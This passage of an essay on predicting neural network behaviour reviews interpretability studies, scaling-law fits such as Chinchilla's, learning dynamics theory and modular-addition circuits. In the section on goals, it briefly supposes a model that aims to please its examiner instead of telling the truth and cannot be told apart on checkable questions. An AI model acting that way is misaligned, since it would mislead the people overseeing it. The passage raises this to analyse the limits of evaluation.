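Hendrycks and Hiscott add that interpretability research has a poor record. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding a group of components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, but the components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In 2025 DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into separate features, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns "roughly nonexistent", which is too harsh given what researchers have learned about particular circuits.

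They recommend working from the top down, as meteorologists do, by looking for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty. But such a pattern is also a very short summary of a very large model, so it too can miss unusual cases. The comparison of sizes shows only that a paragraph can't reproduce everything the model does. A paragraph might still answer one question about the model, just as one sentence about rule 146 describes what happens to every long run of 1s.

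Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, goes further and says that a manageable theory of a large network is impossible. The theory would be a catalogue of billions of weights, which nobody could use except by running the network. He compares the network to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, he says, we know only that it passes those 120. But someone who can read the table can check each entry by ordinary multiplication. If every entry is correct, "it multiplies" describes the whole table. A long list may or may not have a short description, so researchers have to look for one.

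### What would count as a better level

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, say what researchers should look for. In AI research, "emergence" often means a sudden improvement as models get larger. In one test of three-digit addition, for example, a model with 13 billion weights got 8% right and one with 175 billion got 80%. Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve the word for cases in which summary variables screen off the details beneath them. In terms of probability, this means

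P(future | summary, details) = P(future | summary)

so that anyone who knows the summary gains nothing from knowing the details as well. This is the same idea as the valid coarse-graining of a cellular automaton, but it allows for chance. Fluid dynamics is their standard example, because an engineer can use the pressure and density of water without tracking its molecules.

Krakauer and colleagues call the evidence for such variables in language models provocative but incomplete. One of the best candidates is a representation of the board that researchers found inside OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. If the network relies on this representation, someone who knows the board position can predict, without looking at the weights, which moves the network will treat as legal. However, a later study described the representation as a large "bag of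 heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that it causes the network's predictions.

A network might not have a good summary of its weights. Atoms of one kind are all alike, so any order in a crystal comes from simple interactions among them, whereas training adjusts each weight separately to fit a complicated world. In the extreme case, a network could match the world detail by detail and have no good summary.

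### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

We can test whether complete low-level data leads to a good higher-level description by studying a system whose higher-level description is already known. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) chose the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. The Atari video game system used a close variant. Other engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, and built a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used it to run the opening seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, treated each game as a behaviour, and analyzed the recordings with standard neuroscience methods.

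First they disabled the transistors one at a time by fixing each in its "on" state, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. In 1,560 cases none of the games started. In 186 cases exactly one game failed, because the transistor belonged to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two digits, that the game happened to need at that point. The chip has no transistors dedicated to Donkey Kong, though these single-game failures might suggest that it does.

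The other methods gave similarly mixed results. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel, though they had no direct role in setting it. Average activity across regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the rhythms were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for whether one region influences another found some true connections and missed others. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

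None of this recovered the account that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

The experiment shows that a complete record of the parts, analyzed with these methods, can yield true but unhelpful facts and some misleading ones. Engineers understand the chip at every level, so the experiment doesn't show that it is unintelligible. Jonas and Kording blame the approach, and say they could have looked for adders if they had known such chips contain them. They would also have learned more from programs that repeat a single operation than from whole games. The simulator ran the games using only the wiring and the behaviour of a transistor, so the experiment doesn't show that low-level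 prediction fails either. However, the chip is an easy case in one respect, because people designed it in modules and had a good description of it before it existed, which nobody can assume of a trained network.

### A fly brain predicted from its wiring

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, had much more success with a wiring diagram. They simulated about 127,000 neurons of an adult fruit fly, using a map of the connections and a prediction of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. The neurons in the model are very simple:

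dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest))/T
dg/dt = −g/τ

Here v is a neuron's voltage, which drifts back towards its resting value V_rest, and g is its recent input, which fades. T and τ set how fast these changes happen. Whenever a neuron fires, g jumps in each neuron it connects to, by an amount proportional to the number of connections between them. A neuron fires when its voltage rises from −52 to −45 millivolts, and then the voltage resets. Shiu and colleagues took every value from earlier work except one, the strength of a single connection.

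When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the signal reached MN9, a neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthpart, in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, the signal reached MN9 in only 1 of 100 runs. The shuffling kept the overall distribution of strengths, so the distribution was no substitute for the individual values.

They also tested the model on living flies, using light to switch on 106 types of neuron. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the flies extend their mouthparts, and 10 of them did. So did 4 of the 95 types predicted not to. The model was therefore right about 101 types, although always predicting "no" would have been right about 92. More surprisingly, the model correctly predicted that a group of taste neurons would suppress feeding, even though earlier work had linked them to attraction to mild salt.

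Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91% agreed with experiment. Excluding the light experiment, in which "no" was usually the right answer, the figure was 84%. The errors had identifiable causes. Every simulated neuron is silent until something excites it, so switching on an inhibitory neuron alone has no effect. The model also leaves out the chemical signals that spread through the brain without following the wiring.

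Shiu and colleagues silenced neurons one at a time, much as Jonas and Kording had disabled transistors. The fly results were more useful because Shiu's team studied a specific behaviour and already knew which neurons sense sugar and which move the mouthpart. That knowledge came from decades of work on flies, not from the wiring diagram. Their model is also a higher-level description, because it leaves out the shapes and all the internal chemistry of neurons. So the fly model is evidence against the general claim that wiring is the wrong level, but it doesn't show that wiring is enough without knowledge of what the inputs and outputs mean.

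### Whether the patterns are really missing

None of these cases shows that a complete lower-level description gives wrong predictions. Dennett's Martians are right about the car and the wine, and a forward pass gives a network's exact output. The Martians don't know that many other finger movements would have had the same effect, but with unlimited computing power they could find out by changing the movements in a simulation and rerunning it. They could even search through possible summaries for valid ones, as Israeli and Goldenfeld did with blocks of cells. Philosophers call patterns weakly emergent when they follow from the details but may take a long calculation to find.

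Sometimes the calculation is short. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, by Gao and Ganguli (2015), includes a simulated network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions. The network is linear, meaning that it only multiplies and adds. Leaving out random noise, its activity x changes at each step to W·x, where W is a table of 25 million connection strengths. In such a network W equals A·B, where B turns 5,000 numbers into six and A turns six back into 5,000. Let z = B·x be the six-number summary. Its next value is

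B·(A·B·x) = (B·A)·z

and B·A has only 36 entries. Anyone with the full list of connections can derive this summary by standard algebra and then ignore the other details. Language models are not linear, so no such general recipe exists for them.

Even the Martians would need to know which summary somebody wanted. "Bringing the boss to dinner" covers a vast range of particle arrangements that have little in common physically, and no law of physics groups them together. Similarly, nobody can calculate from the weights how often a model gives dangerous advice until someone specifies which outputs count as dangerous.

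### Why goals and habits can mislead

People can't do what the Martians do, so they rely on higher-level descriptions. Krakauer and colleagues call folk psychology, which explains people by their beliefs and desires, a successful theory in many ways. Users and developers describe language models in similar terms and often predict their behavior well.

The small loan network from the beginning shows how such a description can fail. Suppose x₁ is an applicant's income and x₂ is their debt. Testers try only applicants whose debts are either under half their income or greater than all of it, and conclude that the network approves anyone who earns more than they owe. Then someone applies with an income of 1 and a debt of 0.7. The output is 2 × 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the network refuses the loan. The testers had no warning because their rule and the network's actual boundary, a debt of half the income,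 agree on everyone they had tried.

Goals raise the same problem. A model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to please its examiner will give the same answers as long as the examiner can recognize a false one. Both descriptions predict those answers perfectly and differ only on questions that the examiner can't check. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), a note in the archive of Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, argues that ideas such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that it is a mistake to demand a definition of belief that works in every possible state of the world. But anyone who uses an approximate theory still needs to know where it stops working.

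In physics, the lower-level theory often shows where the higher-level description fails. The equations for fluids fail in very thin air, and engineers can roughly predict when, because the theory of molecules gives the average distance a molecule travels between collisions. The equations work only when that distance is small compared with the object in the flow. For the loan network, the table of four cases gives the exact boundary, and a tester who had it would know which applicants to try next. Nobody has an equivalent for large language models that shows how far a description of a model's goals can be trusted.

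## The view that laws of training will predict aggregate behaviour

Simon and colleagues argue that neural networks will get a theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would be similar in kind to the theory of molecules, which lets engineers work out where the equations for fluids stop holding. It would start from the process that produces the weights, not from the finished weights. The people who train a network already know the rules by which its weights change and can record every weight, gradient and loss during training, so the main obstacle is complexity. Simon and colleagues see almost no hope of a theory that tracks individual weights in a practical network. They want learning mechanics to predict aggregate quantities, such as the average loss, and to be accurate in typical cases, even if it can't give guarantees for the worst ones.

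Wolfram doubted that regularities in training would concern anything people want to know. Whether he is right depends on which quantities the laws cover. Where the laws come from also matters, because a formula fitted to past training runs can predict the next run without using the complete description.

### The case for a theory

Simon and colleagues offer five kinds of evidence. One is that theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. Another comes from studying limits, such as a network with infinitely many neurons in each layer. Physicists derive the gas law PV = nRT in a similar way, by imagining infinitely many particles. In an infinitely wide network, equations describe the neurons as a population, and no single neuron matters. What the network can learn depends on how theorists scale the weights in its last layer. If they divide those weights by the square root of the width,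 the network's internal features barely change during training, but if they divide them by the width itself, the features change to suit the data.

Some measured quantities, especially the average loss, also follow simple equations. Theorists have worked out what several training settings do and how they trade off. For example, doubling both the learning rate and the number of examples per step, while halving the number of steps, leaves the path of training nearly unchanged. Networks of different designs also often end up alike. For instance, two differently built image generators can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. The evidence that different networks also develop similar internal representations is weaker, because it depends on how researchers measure similarity.

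Sceptics point out that able people have looked for such a theory for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that the most interesting systems are only a few years old, that experiments on them are quick, and that major sciences also took decades. They admit that the objects theorists understand are far simpler than language models, and they expect progress from one to the other to be slow, but engineers already use partial theories of single components. Some critics want a theory of data instead, and Simon and colleagues think both are necessary. Others expect AI systems to work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that experts will probably remain involved for some time, and that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can read.

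These replies show that a theory is possible, but not that anyone will find one. The solved cases are better evidence, because we can check what went into each prediction.

### A network whose learning curve has a formula

A deep linear network is a neural network without the nonlinear functions between its layers. With two layers, its output is W₂·W₁·x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. The output is a linear function of the input, but the weights change nonlinearly during training because each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's weights.

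Simon and colleagues credit a 2014 paper by Saxe and colleagues with the main result. If the components of the input are uncorrelated and have equal spread, the mapping the network has to learn splits into separate modes, each linking one pattern in the input to one pattern in the output. Each mode has a strength s that can be computed from the training data. If the starting weights also line up with the modes, each mode develops independently of the others.

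For a single mode, the two layers reduce to two numbers, a and b. The network's own version of the link is u = a·b, and the loss is ½(s − a·b)². If the steps are very small, gradient descent becomes

da/dt = b·(s − a·b)
db/dt = a·(s − a·b)

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, so a² = b² = u. The product rule then gives

du/dt = b·(da/dt) + a·(db/dt) = 2u·(s − u)

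and the solution, for a starting value u₀, is

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)·e^(−2st))

This is an S-shaped curve. While u is tiny, it grows slowly because its growth rate is proportional to u. It then rises quickly and levels off at s. It reaches half its final value at t = ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s), so stronger modes develop first. With u₀ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.01, a mode of strength 4 is half learned after roughly 100 steps, a mode of strength 1 after 350, and a mode of strength ¼ after 1,100. The loss therefore drops, pauses and drops again, even though the update rule never changes.

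In this case, the starting weights, the data and the learning rate are enough to calculate the loss after a million steps without running any of them. The formula also shows that the only facts about the training data that affect learning are the modes and their strengths. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, but nobody has a formula for when they will learn each.

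Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, doubt that an equally exact theory will ever cover realistic networks. The architecture, the data and the training procedure all affect the result, and a small change to a solvable model can make it unsolvable. Rubin and colleagues therefore predict only how quantities scale. They illustrate this with the integral of g(x/P) over all x. Substituting x = P·y shows that the integral equals P times a number that depends only on g, so doubling P doubles the integral whatever g is. They use similar but less rigorous arguments to estimate how the number of examples a network needs grows with its dimensions, and they checked the estimates on small networks of several designs.

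### Following training when the steps are large

The formula for a single mode assumes tiny steps, but practical training uses larger ones. For the loss ½Sx², where S is the curvature, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If η is 0.01 and S is 150, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so x alternates in sign but shrinks towards zero. If S is 210, each step multiplies x by −1.1, so x still alternates in sign but grows without limit. This divergence happens whenever S is above 2/η, which is 200 here.

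The sharpness of a network's loss is its curvature in the direction where it curves most. In the network with one mode, the sharpness at the solution a = b = √s is 2s. Gradient descent with a learning rate above 1/s therefore can't settle there, although the formula for tiny steps predicts that it will.

In larger networks, the sharpness usually rises during training until it reaches 2/η, for reasons that theorists can't yet fully explain. The weights then begin to swing back and forth, and the loss goes up. By the usual theory the swings should grow until training fails, but instead the sharpness suddenly drops and the swings die down. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, build on an explanation that Damian and others had found earlier. If the weights are a distance x from their average position w, in the sharpest direction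 v, the gradient is approximately

∇L(w) + x·S·v + ½x²·∇S(w)

The middle term produces the swings, and it averages out because x keeps changing sign. But x² is never negative, so the last term always pushes towards weights with lower sharpness, which removes the cause of the swings.

Averaging over the swings gives a smooth equation, the central flow:

dw/dt = −η·[∇L(w) + ½σ²·∇S(w)]

Here σ² is the average of x². Cohen and colleagues set it to the one value that holds the sharpness at 2/η, which is σ² = 2·(∇S·(−∇L))/|∇S|². They require the sharpness to stay there because it does so in experiments. A more general version of the theory covers swings in several directions at once.

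They compared the flow with actual training for six architectures. Three trained on part of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures, and the other three, including a transformer, learned to sort sequences. In one run with a learning rate of 0.01, a vision transformer reached the limit of 200 in one direction around step 2,900 and in a second around step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the real weights throughout, while the equation for tiny steps drifted away from them.

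The individual swings are often chaotic and very sensitive to the starting point, but their average size is predictable, and only that average seems to affect the long-term path. This resembles rule 146, where a change in the detailed pattern could spread without affecting the labels, except that the central flow is only approximate.

Computing the central flow requires repeated estimates of the sharpness and its gradient, which take so much more computation than ordinary training that Cohen and colleagues could do it only for small networks. The equation is more useful for drawing general conclusions. From it they prove that the loss along the smooth path never rises, even while the measured loss jumps up and down. They also show that the learning rate η sets the speed of training and keeps it in regions where the sharpness is at most 2/η, so a higher rate can change which network training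 produces as well as how soon.

The derivation is informal, and the flow becomes less accurate at high learning rates, in networks with ReLUs, and with the loss function that language models use. The derivation also covers only full-batch training, in which every step uses the whole dataset. In practice, each step uses a small random sample, and Cohen and colleagues were unsure whether any single smooth path describes that process.

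Others have since worked on these gaps. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the central flow mathematically, assuming that the loss forms a sharp valley. *Edge Flow* (2026) gives an alternative equation that also reproduces how the sharpness overshoots 2/η before settling. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) extends the approach to random samples. It gives equations for the average and spread of the weights and tests them against groups of trained networks.

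### Tuning a narrow network to set up a wide one

Engineers need to choose settings before an expensive training run. A learning rate that suits a network 256 neurons wide is usually too high for one 8,192 wide, because each neuron in the wider network adds up more inputs. The starting weights are random, so many of the inputs' contributions cancel, and the total over n inputs grows only as √n. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of those changes add up and grow as n. To keep both totals steady, the starting weights have to shrink as 1/√n and the changes to them as 1/n. For the middle layers, with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, this means dividing the learning rate by 32 when the width goes from 256 to 8,192.

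The maximal update parameterization, or μP, is a full set of such rules. It sets the learning rate to η₀·widthᶜ. Theory supplies the exponent c for each kind of layer, and engineers find η₀ by trial on a narrow network. As Simon and colleagues describe it, the theory starts from all the ways of scaling a network for which training neither blows up nor leaves the network unchanged. At infinite width, some of these freeze the internal features, and the rest, including μP, let them develop. In experiments on transformers of several widths, the best learning rate fell as width increased under the standard rules and stayed nearly constant under μP.

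μP predicts the best setting for a wide network that nobody has trained yet, but not how well the network will perform. The description of the network provides part of this prediction, because the exponent comes from the equations of training, but η₀ still comes from experiments. The mathematics strictly applies only to infinite width. How well tuning transfers in practice depends on how quickly the best setting stops changing as networks get wider, which theorists have only partly explained.

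### Predicting the loss of Chinchilla

The most widely used laws of training predict the average loss per token. Hoffmann and colleagues, the DeepMind team behind Chinchilla, trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and just over 16 billion weights. They then fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. The other two terms are the cost of having a finite network and finite data.

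Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants did not fit the published results. They recovered the data for 240 runs from the positions and colours of points in a figure, and their own fit was

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding the constants for publication had made the fit worse still.

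Chinchilla's makers used about 20 training tokens for each of its 70 billion weights, or 1.4 trillion. N^0.3478 is then about 5,915 and D^0.3658 about 27,740, so

L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

A loss of 1.974 means the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of e^(−1.974), or about 14%. Doubling both the weights and the data takes about four times the computation, multiplies the last two terms by 0.786 and 0.776, and lowers the loss to 1.940.

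With the original constants, before rounding, the same calculation gives 1.921 for Chinchilla. The two fits differ by 0.053, more than the 0.034 gained by quadrupling the computation. The original constants also imply that developers should use about 70 tokens per weight, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which agrees with the other two methods that Hoffmann and colleagues tried. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tried three ways of counting a model's weights and found that small differences in the count do not change that conclusion.

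The five constants come from fitting the formula to measured losses, not from the description of a network. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) sets out the standard procedure, which starts from a grid of guesses, 4,500 for this formula. A program adjusts each guess to bring the formula closer to the measured losses, and the researchers keep the best result. Someone with only a list of sizes and losses could make the same forecast without ever seeing the code or the weights. The forecast's success shows that average loss is predictable, but not that the prediction came from the complete description.

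Simon and colleagues compare such laws to Kepler's, which described the orbits of planets before anyone could explain them. Clairaut could calculate the return of Halley's comet from the law of gravity, but no theory yet reliably predicts a language model's exponents α and β from its data and architecture in realistic settings. Until one does, engineers who change either have to do new training runs to check the constants.

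### When the loss falls but the score does not

A large improvement in one skill can barely change a model's average loss. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a smaller model gives these answers a probability of 1% and a larger model gives them 90%. The larger model has learned arithmetic, but this lowers its average loss by only ln(90)/10,000, or 0.00045.

A score can get worse while the loss improves. A model might give the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.2 and the most likely wrong answer 0.1, and so answer correctly. If a larger model gives them 0.3 and 0.4, its loss on the right answer is 1.20 instead of 1.61, but it chooses the wrong answer.

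*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) contrasts the well-established laws for loss with the inconclusive research on particular abilities. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a usable trend.

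The choice of text for measuring the loss could also reverse a conclusion. On a question-answering test called CoQA, models trained on the RedPajama text collection seemed to improve faster than models trained on another collection, C4, when the loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to improve faster. Trends also differed between research projects. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean law in one project but rose and fell in another.

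Lourie and colleagues limit their finding to current practice, and better methods might remove some of the irregularity. In one project, a reading test called BoolQ showed no trend only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports better results from fitting accuracy directly to training computation. Its forecasts for runs up to 6.7 times larger were off by less than 3 percentage points on average. But the fit used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so it can't predict when models will start to succeed at a task that all smaller models fail.

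*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a neural network trained to make the forecasts. The network predicts a model's later accuracy on 66 tasks from the model's accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. The average error is 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. The network learned from the records of publicly available models, so its forecasts also depend on past runs and not on a derivation from the description.

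The Chinchilla formula also applies only to pretraining, and models are usually trained further afterwards. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that models pretrained with similar amounts of computation can differ a lot in how well they reason or follow instructions, and that later training further complicates the relationship between computation and ability. It therefore estimates the score a developer could attain with a given budget, rather than the score a particular model will get.

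Wolfram's doubt was too strong for average loss, which developers want to know when they plan a training run. His doubt is more justified for particular abilities, because forecasts work on some tasks and fail on others, and researchers cannot reliably tell in advance which. Even a correct forecast of a test score does not identify which questions the model will get wrong.

Simon and colleagues also expect learning mechanics to be "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own". They point out that people invented deep learning because it is so hard to write down a mathematical function that tells dogs from cats by their pixels. The field's equations have variables for weights, data and sharpness, but not for concepts such as dogs, honesty or dangerous advice. Simon and colleagues therefore compare learning mechanics to physics, and the study of a model's abilities,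 personality and goals to psychology. They expect mechanistic interpretability to connect the two, as biology connects physics to psychology.

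## The view that trained weights can be reverse-engineered

Mechanistic interpretability starts from the finished weights instead of the training process. Researchers in this field believe that training leaves structure in the weights that people can recover, much as an engineer can work out what a compiled program does without its source code. If they are right, a correct account of that structure will be shorter than the list of weights and will predict the network's behaviour on inputs nobody has tried. The claim is easiest to check on a network small enough to study completely.

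### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with roughly 226,000 weights to add two whole numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 150 − 113 = 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump grokking.

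Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds numbers as people do on a clock, by turning them into angles. For a frequency k, the number a sits on a circle at the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113. The first weight matrix supplies the sine and cosine of this angle for each of the two inputs. The middle of the network combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
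sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The last weights then compare the result with the angle of every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

When k = 14, each step of 1 turns the angle by 44.6 degrees. With full turns removed, the angle is 140.2 degrees for 100 and 70.1 degrees for 50. The first identity gives −0.768 × 0.341 − 0.640 × 0.940 = −0.864, and the second gives −0.504. These are the cosine and sine of 210.3 degrees, the angle for 37.

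A single frequency barely separates the wrong answer 45 from the correct answer 37. Eight steps of 44.6 degrees make almost a full turn, so 45 sits only 3.2 degrees from 37 and scores 0.998. The network separates them more clearly by adding the scores from five frequencies. The table weights these frequencies equally, although the network gives each its own weight.

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
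|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Five frequencies and five multipliers make a far shorter description than 226,000 weights. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues used this sum in place of the real scores, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the scores that the formula left out was not improving the network's predictions. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, while removing all the others improved it.

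An even shorter account, "it adds modulo 113", predicts the answers just as well. But the longer one also predicts what will happen when someone alters the network, and it shows what happened before the jump in accuracy. Nanda and colleagues measured how well earlier versions of the network did using only the five frequencies. This score began to improve well before accuracy on unseen pairs did. The circuit, their term for the group of components that does the addition, had formed gradually, and the jump came later, while the network was losing what it had memorized.

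The researchers took the five frequencies from the finished network and had no way to calculate in advance when the jump would come, so this was not a forecast. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Varma and colleagues did make successful forecasts using a related explanation, in which grokking is a competition between a memorizing circuit and a more efficient general one. They predicted two effects and then confirmed them in experiments. In ungrokking, a network that has learned the general solution loses it when training continues on too little data. In semi-grokking, the delayed jump reaches only partial accuracy.

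### What later work revised

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. In one version, they fixed the attention step so that it always averaged the two inputs. The average of two points on a circle lies inside the circle, at the angle halfway between them, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. Zhong and colleagues found that this network works out which slice of the disc the point falls in, so they named the method "pizza" and called the earlier one "clock". A pizza network's score for each candidate is

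|cos(w(a−b)/2)|·cos(w(a+b−c))

Because of the extra factor, a network with only one circle should do badly on some pairs of numbers. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs average to the centre, so one circle can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. When Zhong and colleagues cut the network down to a single circle, its overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the formula implies. With three circles, overall accuracy was 91.4%. Someone who knew only that the network adds could not have predicted which pairs would fail.

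Neither account explained how the network's ReLU layer produces the angle of a+b. Earlier researchers had simply run the layer on every input and recorded the results, which Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, count as no understanding of that layer at all. They found that each neuron in a pizza network acts like one thin rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. With w for the frequency and φ for the neuron's own angle, the sum over many neurons approximates

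∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)]·cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(w(a+b−c))

where φ runs over a full circle. The formula requires each neuron's output angle to be twice its input angle, and in the trained weights it almost exactly was. The interpretation also held in another 150 transformers.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) then disputed that there were two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they looked at all the neurons of one frequency together in one of the original clock networks. The inputs to these neurons formed the same disc as in the pizza network, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variation. The researchers conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

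An overlapping team had already proposed one procedure for all these networks. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In a similar way, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the right one is in every group. They also proved that m randomly chosen frequencies are enough if

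m > (2·ln n − 2·ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Here n is the modulus, ρ is the desired probability of success, and the output for the right answer must exceed the output for every other answer by at least δ·m. With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, a modulus of 113 needs six frequencies and a modulus of 113,000 needs only eleven. In networks trained on moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies did grow roughly as the logarithm of n.

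The findings about the circles and the small set of frequencies have held up through all this work. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular structure a robust regularity and cites seven studies that found it. But researchers have repeatedly revised the account of what happens between the circles and the output, even though this network is one of the most studied in the field. The original account had passed its tests on unseen pairs and altered networks, so passing such tests does not guarantee that every step of an account is right.

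### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use an explanation of how a network works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy without any such explanation, but takes a great deal of computation. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof of a bound close to the exact accuracy.

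Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and on average the networks got 99.92% of them right. The networks have attention but no ReLU layer. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by one, and the network then copies whichever number got the most weight. If the inputs are 50, 49, 49 and 49, the 50 gets only about 53% of the weight. If the others are all 40, it gets nearly all of the weight, because a difference of ten multiplies the weight by more than 200,000.

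Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this account to different degrees and ran them on all 151 networks. They measured a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound.

| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
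| Also use the pattern in the attention weights | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one of the mathematical tricks | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second strategy is about four million times shorter than the first. It relies on a proof that if a network of this design is right on certain simpler sequences, it is also right on the more varied ones built from the same numbers. The third is 16 times shorter than the second, but its guarantee is much weaker.

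The bounds get weaker because a proof has to cover the worst case for whatever the account leaves out. In these networks, one simple pattern nearly describes how much attention each number gets, but small irregularities remain. In networks where these irregularities were smaller, the proved accuracy tended to be higher for a proof of the same length. So the tightness of the bound measures how faithful the account is, and the length of the proof measures how much of the network the account compresses.

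The irregularities are also the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks. When a network applies several matrices in sequence, a proof that allows for the worst combination of their small errors can overestimate the actual error so much that it guarantees nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up. If so, a network can behave reliably even when there is no short proof that it does, and a long proof doesn't always mean that researchers have misunderstood the network.

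Even a good bound on accuracy gives little information about individual inputs. A proof that a network is at least 95.3% accurate leaves about 790,000 sequences on which it might be wrong, although it is actually wrong on far fewer. Yip and colleagues used their area formula to bound the output of a ReLU layer without running it on every pair of inputs, but their network only does addition.

### Tracing one answer in a large model

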